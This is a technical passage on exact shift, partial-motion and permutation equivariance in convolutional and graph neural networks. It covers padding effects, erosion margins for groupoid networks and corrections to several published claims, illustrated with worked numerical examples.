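In VGG-16, every output except the central one depends on the padding, and in ResNet-18 every output does. The guarantee is then empty, but the defect may still be small because pixels at the edge of a receptive field often have little influence. To bound the defect in such a network, a checker has to include the border when calculating H.

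### Inputs with a blank margin

The other kind of effective domain includes every output position but only inputs with a blank margin, such as an image of a small object on a black background. If the margin is wide enough, the object stays inside the frame when the input is shifted, and only zeros leave or enter.

For stride 1, a margin of R + |d| on each side is sufficient if every layer maps black regions to black regions. The object's influence then spreads by at most R pixels and never reaches the border, so the network behaves as it would on an infinite black grid. (Masking both the input and the output can make a smaller margin sufficient.) A layer with a positive bias breaks this condition because it turns black into a constant grey, and zero padding in the next layer then creates a visible edge.

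Invariance is easier to obtain than equivariance here. If a network of stride 1 ends in global pooling, and the object stays at least 2R pixels from every border before and after the shift, then no position in the last feature map depends on both the object and the padding. Moving the object moves the outputs that depend on it and leaves the pattern at the border unchanged, so the average or maximum stays the same, even if the network has biases.

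### The margin in Theorem F.5

Duan and colleagues define their effective domain for shifts by cropping the input with a safety margin

M = (largest shift) + Σₗ max(0, rₗ − pₗ)

where rₗ is the radius of layer l's kernel and pₗ its padding. Their Theorem F.5 states that for admissible shifts and inputs in this domain, the network is exactly equivariant.

The formula subtracts the padding from each layer's radius. In most networks the two are equal, so the differences sum to zero and M equals the size of the shift, regardless of the network's depth. Padding keeps the output from shrinking but does not supply the missing pixels.

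A two-layer network on positions 0 to 7 shows the consequence. The first layer computes h = ReLU(x + 1) at each position, and the second sums three neighbouring values of h with zero padding. The input x is 1 at position 4 and 0 elsewhere, and T moves this impulse to position 5. The first layer has radius 0, the second has radius 1 and padding 1, and the shift is 1, so M = 1. The impulse stays at least two pixels from the border.

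| | Values at positions 0 to 7 |
|---|---|
| F(x) | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 |
| F(Tx) | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 2 |
| T′F(x), with a 0 entering | 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3 |
| Defect | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1 |

The theorem is therefore false if it is about inputs with a blank margin of M. Increasing M does not help, because the failure does not depend on the impulse. An entirely blank row has the same defect, (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1), and satisfies any margin requirement.

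The formula also fails if M is read as a margin on the output. Removing one position at each end leaves positions 1 to 6, but the defect at position 1 is 1. The safe-position formula gives 8 − 2 − 1 = 5 positions, from 2 to 6, which are exactly the positions where the defect is zero.

The paper also describes the domain in words, as inputs whose every receptive field stays inside the unpadded region. Taken literally, this excludes every input to a padded network, because the receptive fields of border outputs always include padding. But the proof relies on convolution commuting with a shift at positions where the receptive field does not cross the border. The theorem still holds when it restricts output positions in this way, using the full radius R without subtracting the padding.

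The printed sum also leaves out the strides of earlier layers, so it can understate the radius even without padding. In the network with one stride of 2 described above, the radii add up to 3, but the true radius is 5. The gap grows with depth. U-Net, which labels every pixel of an image, has eighteen 3×3 layers on its longest path. Their radii add up to 18, but weighting them by the strides gives 92.

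### Networks that read position from padding

A convolutional network can learn to use padding to detect position. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same image patch in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner of a picture. A network with one 5×5 kernel, zero padding, a ReLU and global max pooling learned to tell the two positions apart perfectly, although the pooling should have discarded that information.

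For example, a kernel applied to a row of eight pixels, numbered 0 to 7, might copy the value from two places to the right, so that output u equals x(u + 2). An impulse at position 7 then appears in the output at position 5, and the maximum output is 1. An impulse at position 0 would appear at position −2, outside the array, so the maximum output is 0.

In a second experiment, Kayhan and van Gemert trained four-layer networks to decide whether a red block was to the left or the right of a green one. In the training images, the blocks were always near the top for one class and near the bottom for the other. They tested the networks on images with the same arrangement and on images with the two heights swapped. An equivariant network followed by global pooling should do equally well on both.

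| Border handling | Accuracy, heights as in training | Accuracy, heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The networks with no padding or zero padding had learned the height instead of the order of the colours. Removing the padding does not solve the problem, because a pixel at the border contributes to fewer outputs than one in the interior. With a kernel of size 3, the last pixel in a row enters one output without padding and two with zero padding, while an interior pixel enters three. Full convolution adds enough padding that every pixel enters three outputs, which makes the output larger than the input.

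Full convolution does not make every network translation invariant, although Kayhan and van Gemert call it translation invariant and their results support this for the task they tested. If the second layer of the impulse example uses full convolution, an impulse at position 4 produces three outputs of 4, while an impulse at position 0 produces only one. The bias makes the interior different from the zeros outside it, so the edge still affects the output.

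The border can affect a network's output far into an image. In another test, Kayhan and van Gemert placed the patch in one of two corners of a black square and added black borders of increasing width around the square. BagNet-33, which has a receptive field of 33 pixels, could not identify the patch's position once the border was wide. ResNet-18 still could with a border of 128 pixels, which is more than the distance from the centre of a 224-pixel image to its edge. This fits the 2R rule for pooled networks, which allows an influence at up to 434 pixels. However, the two placements were 56 pixels apart, which is not a multiple of ResNet-18's total stride, so alignment with the output grid may also have revealed the position.

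Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether networks trained to recognise objects also encode position. They froze each network's weights and trained one small unpadded layer to predict every pixel's horizontal position from the network's features. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and true positions, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly.

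| Input to the small layer | Photographs | Plain white images |
|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 0.012 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16 features | 0.742 | 0.873 |
| ResNet-152 features | 0.933 | 0.994 |

The white images are the most convincing evidence because they look the same everywhere. Turning off the padding in VGG-16 lowered the correlation on photographs from 0.742 to 0.381. The correlation was 0.101 with features from the first block of layers and 0.657 with those from the fifth, as expected if information spreads inward from the border with each layer.

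Some tasks benefit from the position information that padding provides. When Islam and colleagues trained VGG-16 from scratch to outline objects, it scored 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without, on a measure of overlap with the correct outlines. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a larger study of border handling, found that position information can help or hurt. A network with a large equivariance defect near the border may therefore need that defect for its task.

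### Circular padding as a control

Circular padding removes the border that could act as a landmark, and circular shifts need no filler values. If the stride is also 1, the equivariance equation holds exactly for every input and at every position, so there is no need for an effective domain. In the impulse example, circular padding gives F(x) = (3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3) and F(Tx) = (3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3), which is the same output shifted by one.

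A test with circular padding and circular shifts is a useful control for border effects. If a stride-1 network fails this test by more than rounding error, it must contain a layer that treats positions differently, or a programming error. If it passes but fails with zero padding, the border causes the failure. With a total stride of S, the test works for shifts by multiples of S, provided that the image width is also a multiple of S. A stride of 2 on a ring of seven pixels breaks this condition. It keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, which are unevenly spaced because 6 is next to 0.

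The drawback of circular padding is that it joins the left edge of the picture to the right edge, so the network processes scenes that do not exist. In the red-and-green task, circular padding scored 16 percentage points below full convolution. That task is especially hard for circular padding, because on a ring each block is both to the left and to the right of the other. On ordinary photographs the loss of accuracy can be small. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, trained four standard networks on CIFAR-10 with circular padding and with zero padding. Accuracy with circular padding ranged from 1.4 points lower to 0.4 points higher than with zero padding.

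A more basic limitation is that the guarantee covers only circular shifts, not the movements of a real camera.

### Small shifts and their remedies

According to Chaman and Dokmanić, Azulay and Weiss showed in 2019 that a one-pixel shift can change a convolutional classifier's output with a probability of 30%. This challenged a long-held assumption that such classifiers were nearly invariant to small shifts. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) reports that Azulay and Weiss identified two causes, aliasing and the changing alignment between the image and the positions that strided layers keep.

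Training on shifted images reduces the problem, but only for images like those in the training set. Zhang's anti-aliasing method blurs each feature map before a strided layer discards positions. Suppose a row has a 4 at position 2 and zeros elsewhere. Keeping only the even positions preserves the 4, but a one-pixel shift moves it to position 3, where it is discarded. If each value is first replaced by a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, the even positions contain (0, 2, 0) before the shift and (0, 1, 1) after it. Both sum to 2, so global average pooling gives the same result.

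The next nonlinear step breaks the agreement. If that step computes ReLU(y − 1), the outputs become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), with sums of 1 and 0. Chaman and Dokmanić show that this happens even with an ideal blur, because the two sampled versions still differ and ReLU clips them differently.

"Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks" introduces adaptive polyphase sampling, which chooses the positions to keep based on the image's values. With stride 2, a row has two possible samples, its even and its odd positions, and a two-dimensional image has four. The method keeps the sample with the largest norm. In the ring (0, 0, 4, 0, 1, 0), counting from 0, the even positions hold (0, 4, 1) and the odd positions hold only zeros, so the method keeps the even positions. After a shift by one to the right, the odd positions hold (0, 4, 1), and the method keeps those instead. The two outputs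 are the same except for a possible shift, and this remains true after later convolutions, ReLUs and global pooling.

The table shows how often ResNet-18 assigned an image and its shifted copy to the same class. Tests with circular padding and circular shifts exclude border effects, while tests with zero padding and randomly shifted crops include them.

| Sampling method | CIFAR-10, circular | CIFAR-10, zero padding | ImageNet, circular |
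|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stride | 90.88% | 90.81% | 80.39% |
| Strongest blur | 98.19% | 95.13% | 87.88% |
| Adaptive sampling | 100% | 95.12% | 100% |
| Adaptive sampling with strongest blur | 100% | 96.25% | 99.98% |

The 100% is backed by a proof that assumes no two samples have equal norms. The 99.98% reflects ten ImageNet images where two norms were equal. Adaptive sampling removes the failures caused by stride, so the border must cause the changes in the 5% of predictions that still change with zero padding. Kayhan and van Gemert also found that the causes need separate remedies. On a subset of ImageNet, blurring raised ResNet-18's consistency from 86.4% to 88.3%, full convolution raised it to 88.4%, and both together raised it to 90.0%.

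An exact method also stays more consistent on unfamiliar images. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, consistency fell from 98% to 89% for the blurred network and from 98% to 85% for one trained on shifted images. With adaptive sampling, it stayed at 100%.

Adaptive sampling makes a classifier invariant, but the sampling layer is not equivariant in the usual sense. The shift in its output depends on which sample it selects, and therefore on the image, so no fixed T′ describes it. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the norm with a learned selection rule and adds matching upsampling layers, which make networks with image-sized outputs equivariant.

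An adaptive layer's output can jump when two norms are nearly equal, and the boundary between the choices is curved for the usual Euclidean norm. The network is therefore no longer continuous and piecewise linear, so the exact branch-and-bound search does not apply, although the layer-by-layer proof still does.

### Processing large images in tiles

Safe positions are useful in microscopy, where a single image can contain ten billion pixels, too many to fit in a graphics processor's memory. Software cuts such an image into tiles and processes them one at a time. Any output at least R pixels from a tile's edge depends only on real pixels, just like a safe position in a shifted image, so it has the same value as it would if the network processed the whole image at once.

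*Exact Tile-Based Segmentation Inference for Images Larger than GPU Memory* (2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a procedure for segmenting a large image tile by tile. Each input tile includes an extra border, called the halo, that is at least half the receptive field wide. The software runs the network on each tile, discards the outputs in the halo and joins the remaining outputs. Where a tile meets the edge of the full image, it must use the same padding as the full image would.

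For U-Net, the paper calculates a halo of 92 pixels. The total stride down to the smallest feature map is 16, so tiles must also start at multiples of 16 pixels from the corner of the image. As with the rule for admissible shifts, any other offset would group the pixels differently. The paper rounds the halo up to 96, a multiple of 16, for the same reason. An input tile with 1,024 pixels per side then yields 832 useful pixels per side, and the network processes about 1.5 times as many pixels as the image contains. With 256 pixels per side, only 64 are useful and the factor is 16.

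The procedure requires a fixed, limited receptive field, so it excludes self-attention and layers that average over the whole input. Normalisation can cause the same problem less obviously. *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization* (Buglakova, Archit and colleagues, 2025) traced visible seams in several popular pipelines to normalisation layers. A layer that computes its mean and variance from the current tile gives the same pixel different values in different tiles, however wide the halo. Ordinary batch normalisation with constants fixed after training does not have this problem. Buglakova and colleagues recommend BatchRenorm, a variant that removed the seams in their tests.

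In deeper networks, the receptive field can be larger than any tile that fits in memory, so every output is missing some of its context. Carrara, Kukde and colleagues (2026) reduce the resulting seams in *SWITi* by averaging predictions from many overlapping tiles, so that the errors no longer line up along fixed edges. They tested the method on networks that separate overlapping structures in fluorescence images, and checked each tile for seams with a statistical test. In one set of images, the share of tiles with a detectable seam fell from 96.5% to 49.7%. The test would flag about 5% of tiles by chance in a seamless image, so many seams remained. Their networks also draw random samples, which can disagree at the edge of a tile even when the receptive field fits, and the figures do not separate this effect from missing context.

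## How depth shrinks the region where a partial symmetry holds

When an image is shifted, equivariance holds for every input only at positions far enough from the border for the network's whole receptive field to fit inside the image. If a checker also blanks out part of the input, exact equivariance can hold over a larger region. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (Ibort, Jiménez-Vázquez and Pérez-Pardo, 2026) calculates this larger region for shifts, rotations and reflections that apply to only part of an image. With a single layer, the region includes every pixel that stays inside the image. Stacking layers removes a strip of pixels whose width grows with depth.

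### Partial motions and groupoids

Take a row of five pixels, numbered 0 to 4. A shift of one place to the right carries pixels 0 to 3 onto pixels 1 to 4, and pixel 4 leaves the row. The shift is therefore a partial symmetry, because it carries the region U = {0, 1, 2, 3} onto the region U′ = {1, 2, 3, 4}. A partial motion is a reversible map of this kind between two parts of an image. (Ibort and colleagues use the term "local bisection".)

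Partial motions do not form a group. In a row of five pixels, shifting by three places and then back by two gives a net shift of one place but works only for pixels 0 and 1, whereas shifting by one place directly works for pixels 0 to 3.

A groupoid avoids this problem by treating each pixel separately. It consists of objects, here the pixels, and arrows from one object to another. Two arrows combine only if the second starts where the first ends. Combination is associative, every object has an identity arrow, and every arrow has an inverse. A group is a groupoid with one object. The shifts of a five-pixel row give one arrow for each ordered pair of pixels, 25 in total. A partial motion selects one arrow for each pixel of U, so that the region moves as a whole.

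Alan Weinstein's *Groupoids* (1996) uses a tiled floor to show why bounded patterns need groupoids. An endless tiled floor has a group of symmetries, but shifting a tiled room moves some tiles through the wall. *Material geometry of binary composites* (2021) repeats the example with hexagonal tiles, where each tile keeps its own rotations although the floor as a whole has lost its symmetry. In Weinstein's groupoid of local symmetries, an arrow joins two points only if a motion matches their immediate surroundings, including which parts are tile, grout or outside the room.

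Ibort and colleagues apply the same idea to rectangular images. Their arrows carry each pixel to one of the same type (interior, edge or corner), and the direction pointing into the image must match. An interior pixel has eight symmetries of its own, the rotations and reflections of a square, while an edge or corner pixel has only two, the identity and one reflection.

### The equation for a single layer

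To test a partial motion, we set the input to zero outside U and compare two calculations:

- Move the remaining input to U′, run the network, and read the output on U′.
- Run the network without moving the input, read the output on U, and move that output to U′.

The network is equivariant to the partial motion if the results agree for every input. If the motion maps the whole image onto itself, nothing is masked and the condition becomes the usual F(Tx) = T′F(x).

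For a linear layer, let K(v, u) be the weight with which input pixel u contributes to output pixel v, and let τ be the partial motion. The condition is then

K(τ(v), τ(u)) = K(v, u) for all u and v in U

This is the layer equation restricted to pairs of pixels in U. (If the features have directions, their rotation matrices also appear.) A convolution with zero padding and no bias satisfies this equation for every shift because its weights depend only on the offset between u and v. The padding doesn't break the equation because the mask also replaces the missing pixels with zeros.

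The condition allows more than convolution, because border pixels can have their own weights. For 5×5 kernels with one channel, the eight symmetries of the square leave 6 free weights between interior pixels: one for the centre, two along the axes, two along the diagonals and one shared by all remaining offsets. Connections that involve edges and corners bring the total to 36. Without the symmetry constraints, the same connections would have 75 free weights.

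Ibort and colleagues tested whether the constraints make such a layer easier to identify. They drew random layers from the constrained family and tried to reconstruct them from measurements of their outputs. With 40 measurements, the constrained model recovered the layers to rounding error, while the unconstrained model had a median relative squared error of 0.37. With 80 measurements, both succeeded.

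### Two layers on five pixels

Let L be the layer that replaces each pixel of the five-pixel row with the sum of its two neighbours, counting pixels beyond the ends as zero. L satisfies the masked equation for the shift by one place, but L applied twice does not. The table gives the outputs at pixels 0 to 4 when the input is 1 at pixel 0 and 0 elsewhere. The output at pixel 0 is always 0 because pixel 0 lies outside U′.

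| | Move, then run | Run, then move |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Two layers | 0, 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |

The two-layer results differ at pixel 1. Before the move, the input is at pixel 0, and its value can return there in two steps only through pixel 1, because there is no pixel −1. After the move, the input is at pixel 1, and its value can return through pixel 0 or pixel 2. The extra route passes through pixel 0, which is outside U′.

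Erosion removes the pixels where this can happen. Eroding U by r removes every pixel that is within distance r of an image pixel outside U, or whose new position is within distance r of an image pixel outside U′. In two dimensions, distance means the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets, so a kernel of radius r covers a square 2r + 1 pixels wide.

In the example, eroding by one pixel removes pixel 3, which is next to pixel 4, and pixel 0, which the shift moves to pixel 1, next to its old position. Pixels 1 and 2 remain, and the shift moves them to pixels 2 and 3. The masked equation holds again on this smaller region. For two layers, the weight from a pixel to itself is 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 along the row, so only the two end pixels differ.

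### The margin for linear layers

To find how far we must erode the region for a deeper network, suppose its linear layers have radii r₁, …, rₙ and no biases. The output at pixel v is a sum over paths u₀, u₁, …, uₙ, where u₀ is an input pixel, uₙ = v, and step i has length at most rᵢ. Each path contributes the input value at u₀ multiplied by the weights along the path.

After i steps, the path is at most r₁ + … + rᵢ from its start and at most rᵢ₊₁ + … + rₙ from its end. The smaller of these two numbers limits its distance from the nearer endpoint. The required margin is the largest such limit at any intermediate step:

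ρ = maxᵢ min(r₁ + … + rᵢ, rᵢ₊₁ + … + rₙ)

For n layers of equal radius r, this is ⌊n/2⌋r, because the middle of a path is the part furthest from both ends.

The proof compares the paths from input pixels to output pixels before and after the partial motion. Suppose the input is zero outside the region left by eroding U by ρ, and the output is read only inside that region. Then both endpoints of every relevant path are more than ρ from any image pixel outside U. Every intermediate pixel is within ρ of one endpoint, so the whole path stays in U. The partial motion carries this path to one in U′, and the single-layer equation makes the corresponding weights equal. The same argument works in reverse because erosion also keeps the moved endpoints more than ρ from any image pixel outside U′. The calculations before and after the motion therefore add up the same contributions.

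A motion that carries the whole image onto itself needs no erosion at any depth, in agreement with the layer-by-layer proof.

### Nonlinear layers and biases

The path argument fails at a nonlinear step because we can no longer process each path's contribution separately and add the results. If two paths contribute 3 and −2, ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. We can instead compare the two calculations one feature map at a time.

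After the first layer, the feature maps match at every pixel of U, because the mask has removed all inputs that could cause a difference. The second layer combines values up to r₂ away, so its outputs match only at pixels further than r₂ from the edge of the matching region. Each later layer removes another strip in the same way. The total margin is

r₂ + r₃ + … + rₙ

or (n − 1)r for equal radii. (In the printed proof, the matching regions shrink from the already eroded domain. They should shrink from U, or the margin counts twice.)

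Ibort and colleagues attribute the larger margin to nonlinearity, but the decisive factor is whether a layer can turn a blank input into a nonzero output. A bias can do this without any nonlinear step. Take a row of seven pixels and three layers, each of which sums the two neighbours, and let the first layer also add 1 at every pixel. For a blank input, the feature maps are:

| | Values at pixels 0 to 6 |
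|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| After layer 3 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 |

For a shift by one place, the linear margin of ⌊3/2⌋ = 1 leaves pixels 1 to 4, with outputs 3, 4, 4, 4. These move to pixels 2 to 5, with outputs 4, 4, 4, 3, so the equivariance equation fails. A margin of 2 leaves pixels 2 and 3, which move to pixels 3 and 4. All of these have output 4, so the equation holds.

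The smaller margin ρ is enough for a nonlinear network without biases if its activation function maps 0 to 0, as ReLU and tanh do. A pixel outside U after layer i is more than ρ away from the eroded region. By the definition of ρ, either the first i layers cannot carry any input that far, so the pixel's value is still zero, or the remaining layers cannot carry its value back to the output region. The same applies outside U′. Differences outside U and U′ therefore never affect the comparison, and inside these regions the feature maps match wherever they can affect the output region.

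Most image classifiers have biases, or batch normalisation that adds constants, so the larger margin is the safe choice for them. One passage of the paper still recommends the linear margin for all stacked networks. A tester who followed that advice could reject a correctly programmed network.

### Masked inputs and arbitrary inputs

Both margins apply when the input is zero outside the eroded region. With arbitrary inputs, the first layer can also combine pixels that do not correspond, so the region shrinks by another strip of width r. The margin becomes nr, the full receptive-field radius in the formula for safe positions. The table compares the three margins for four layers of radius 2 and a row of 32 pixels shifted by one place.

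| Input | Layers | Margin | Four layers of radius 2 | Pixels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Linear, no biases | ⌊n/2⌋r | 4 | 23 |
| Masked | Nonlinear, with biases | (n − 1)r | 6 | 19 |
| Arbitrary | Either | nr | 8 | 15 |

The claim for the larger regions is weaker because it applies to an object on a black background, or a photograph whose surroundings a tester has blacked out, but not to an ordinary photograph that fills the frame.

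The order of the layers also matters when their radii differ. For radii 1, 3, 1, 1, the three margins are 2, 5 and 6. Moving the widest layer to the front (3, 1, 1, 1) changes them to 3, 3 and 6. The nonlinear margin shrinks from 5 to 3 because the mask protects only the first layer.

If a network sums the outputs of two parallel branches, the larger of their margins is enough for the sum. A residual connection around a block therefore leaves that block's margin unchanged.

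### A test on 310 partial motions

Ibort and colleagues checked the linear theory numerically on a grid of 7×6 pixels. They drew random layers of radius 1 that satisfy the single-layer condition and measured the largest difference between the two sides of the masked equation.

| Network and region | Motions | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, full domain | 310 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Two layers, full domain | 310 | 1.92 |
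| Two layers, eroded by one pixel | 82 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Two layers, whole-image symmetries of a square grid | 8 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

On the full domain, the two-layer network violated the equation for 276 of the 310 motions. Eroding the domain by one pixel reduced every difference to rounding error, as expected from the theorem.

This grid has 508 partial motions that respect the border, but the test that the paper calls exhaustive covers only 310. The identity, the half-turn and the two reflections along the axes each fit in 9 × 7 = 63 positions. The two quarter-turns and the two diagonal reflections each fit in 8 × 8 = 64. A search finds exactly 310 if it limits the translation after each rotation or reflection to 6 columns and 5 rows. That limit is too low because, for example, a reflection that sends column c to column t − c can fit with t as large as 10. The theorem still covers the 198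 motions that the test omits.

### Why an empty domain is not a pass

For 228 of the 310 motions, eroding by one pixel left no pixels at all. The masked equation then has nothing to compare, so any network satisfies it. A program that reports a difference of zero in these cases makes an untested motion look as if it had passed perfectly. Ibort and colleagues therefore record such cases as not applicable.

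The distinction matters more as networks get deeper, because wider margins leave more domains empty. If a tester counted empty domains as passes, adding layers could improve a network's score without making it any more equivariant. In a row of 32 pixels shifted by one place, layers with kernels of size 3 leave at least one pixel to check up to these depths:

- 31 layers for masked inputs, if the layers are linear and have no biases
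- 16 layers for masked inputs, if the layers are nonlinear and have biases
- 15 layers for arbitrary inputs

### The trained network that failed at the smaller margin

Ibort and colleagues also trained networks to solve Poisson's equation on a 16×12 grid. This equation describes, for example, the steady temperature of a plate with heat sources inside it and fixed temperatures along its edge. Every network had four layers of radius 2, so the linear margin was 4 and the nonlinear margin was 6.

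Each layer of one nonlinear network satisfied the partial symmetries exactly, with biases and activation functions chosen to preserve them. The test motion was a quarter-turn that moves one corner of the image to another. Before erosion, it applies to an 11×11 block of pixels.

| Erosion | Pixels left | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 36 | 0.096 |
| 6 | 25 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

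The corresponding linear network passed at erosion 4, with a difference of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵. The nonlinear network's failures at 4 and 5 refute the claim that the linear margin is enough for every network with equivariant layers, and Ibort and colleagues corrected their result for nonlinear networks accordingly. The pass at 6 is a single numerical test, but the feature-map argument proves that this margin is sufficient. Without any erosion, the nonlinear network was equivariant under the reflections and the half-turn of the whole rectangle, to within rounding error.

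### What ordinary networks learned

The same tests included ordinary convolutional networks with zero padding, trained on the same task. These networks, even a nonlinear one, passed the partial-shift tests to within rounding error. The nonlinear network's result fits the argument about biases, because it appears to have no biases, given that it has exactly as many parameters as its linear counterpart.

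The networks were far from equivariant under the other motions. For the three linear convolutional networks, the worst relative difference was between 1.2 and 2.0 on the partial motions, and between 1.3 and 1.4 on the reflections and half-turn of the whole image. For the nonlinear network, the differences were 1.4 and 1.5. For comparison, two uncorrelated outputs of equal size would have a relative difference of about 1.4.

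Ibort and colleagues conclude that training did not produce even approximate partial equivariance. For reflections of the whole image, however, the best ordinary network could be roughly symmetric on the task's data, even if it is far from symmetric on arbitrary images. The exact solution of the task respects these reflections, and the network's relative squared error was about 0.01, which is an error of about 10% in the output. If mirrored inputs are as typical as the originals, the network's outputs for an input and its mirror image can therefore differ by at most about 20% on average. The measured difference was much larger, probably because the measure used for linear networks gives every pattern of pixels equal weight, including patterns unlike the smooth inputs in the task.

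The exact solution does not respect the partial motions either, because the temperature at one point depends on the whole plate, including its distance from every edge. On an 8×6 grid, Ibort and colleagues measured violations of 14% to 26% in the exact solution for partial shifts and a partial quarter-turn. So a network that passes these tests is not necessarily more accurate.

The linear network with separate weights for edges and corners had a relative squared error of about 0.0025, a quarter of that of the best ordinary network. A zero-padded network with rotation and reflection symmetry built into its kernels also passed all the symmetry tests, but its error was about 0.03, three times that of the best ordinary network. Removing the connections between edge and interior pixels from the most accurate network roughly doubled its error, which suggests that its advantage came largely from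 how it used the boundary values.

### Limits of the theory and tests

The experiments were small, with grids of at most 192 pixels and networks of at most 8,100 parameters. The symmetry tests on trained networks used only one training run per network. Groupoid networks are also new. Astwood's *Theoretical Aspects of Lie Groupoid and Lie Algebroid Equivariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), which develops a version for continuous spaces, notes that applications have only begun to appear.

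The margins are useful only if each layer has a short reach. Global pooling, unrestricted attention and normalisation by an average over the image do not. In a nonlinear network with biases, using any of these operations after the first layer makes the margin as wide as the image, so every partial motion has an empty domain. Restricting the operation to a small window that moves with the image avoids this.

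The implementation also requires a rectangular grid with the same resolution throughout the network. Ibort and colleagues leave strided layers and pooling between resolutions to future work. These would need rules for matching partial motions on fine and coarse grids. Curved borders are also difficult, because a rigid motion that matches the border's direction at one point may not match its curvature.

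## Permutation equivariance of graph networks

A graph network can be exactly equivariant at every node because renumbering the nodes of a graph loses no information. It therefore needs no effective domain, unlike a convolutional network on a finite image, where a shift pushes pixels over the border. A check of permutation equivariance must relabel the edges together with the features, but one published statement of the property omits the edges.

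### Relabelling nodes and edges together

If a permutation matrix P relabels the nodes, the property to check is

F(PX, PAPᵀ) = PF(X, A) for every P, X and A

With sum aggregation, row u of the matrix AX is the sum of the features of u's neighbours. After relabelling, the layer computes

(PAPᵀ)(PX) = PA(PᵀP)X = P(AX)

because PᵀP is the identity matrix. Mean aggregation also divides each row by the node's number of neighbours, its degree. If D is the diagonal matrix of degrees, the relabelled graph has degree matrix PDPᵀ, and

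(PDPᵀ)⁻¹(PAPᵀ)(PX) = P(D⁻¹AX)

(A node without neighbours needs a fixed default value, such as 0.) The same cancellation applies to the graph convolutional network (GCN), a common design that divides node v's contribution to node u by the square root of the product of their degrees.

Maximum aggregation is not a matrix product, so we prove equivariance by comparing neighbourhoods directly. Suppose the relabelling sends node u to π(u). The neighbours of π(u) in the new graph are the nodes π(v) for each old neighbour v of u, and π(v) carries the old feature x(v). Node π(u) therefore receives the same collection of features that u did, possibly in a different order. Any aggregation that ignores order, such as a maximum, sum or mean, gives the same result. The update function is the same at every node, so the new features also match, and induction over the layers extends the result to the whole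 network.

The same relabelling must be applied to the features and the edges. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (2024) correctly attributes the equivariance of message passing to the equivariance of each operation, but its formula multiplies the features by P and maps the adjacency matrix A to PᵀAP, which applies the inverse relabelling to the edges. For example, if the path 1–2–3 is relabelled by 1→2→3→1, the old middle node becomes node 3, but PᵀAP puts node 1 in the middle. A test based on this formula would reject a correct network. Testing only swaps would not reveal the mistake, because a swap is its own inverse.

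### When the graph stays fixed

Duan and colleagues state a different property. For a fixed graph with sum or mean aggregation, they claim that F(PX) = PF(X) for every permutation P and all features X, because P commutes with the degree-normalised adjacency matrix. In general it does not. If the layer is F(X) = AX, the claim requires APX = PAX for every X, and therefore

AP = PA, or equivalently PAPᵀ = A

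A permutation that satisfies this equation is a graph automorphism, a relabelling that leaves the edges unchanged. Only a graph with no edges, or with every possible edge, has all permutations as automorphisms.

The path 1–2–3 with features X = (1, 0, 0) shows the difference. Its sum aggregation gives AX = (0, 1, 0).

| | Swap nodes 1 and 2 | Swap nodes 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Moved features, PX | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
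| Move, then aggregate, APX | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Aggregate, then move, PAX | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Defect | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

Swapping the end nodes of the path is an automorphism, so there is no defect. Swapping only the values of nodes 1 and 2 creates a defect because it puts the value 1 on the middle node, which has two neighbours instead of one. If the edges move too, node 1 becomes the middle of the path, the aggregation gives (1, 0, 0), and the defect disappears.

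Degree normalisation does not make a GCN equivariant to every permutation when only the node features are permuted. The normalised matrix has nonzero off-diagonal entries exactly where the graph has edges, so a permutation that commutes with it must preserve the edges. A branch-and-bound search on H(X) = F(PX) − PF(X) would therefore find counterexamples for most permutations even if the network were programmed correctly. A checker can avoid these false alarms by replacing the adjacency matrix A with PAPᵀ in the copy of the network that computes F(PX).

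The fixed-graph property holds for every automorphism of the graph, because when PAPᵀ = A, the relabelling property becomes F(PX, A) = PF(X, A). For a single aggregation step it holds only for automorphisms, but some whole networks also satisfy it for other permutations. In a graph of two separate edges, for example, summing over neighbours twice returns each node's original value, so the result is equivariant to all 24 permutations of the four nodes, although only 8 are automorphisms.

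### Why someone might want the fixed-graph property

Huang, Levie and Villar (2023), in *Approximately Equivariant Graph Networks*, use the distinction from physics between passive and active symmetries. Relabelling a graph and its features together is a passive symmetry because it changes only the description, while moving features on a fixed graph is an active symmetry because it can change the situation described. For example, swapping the left and right joints of a human skeleton turns a left-handed person into a right-handed one, and exchanging the traffic readings of a motorway junction and a village crossroads changes the traffic described.

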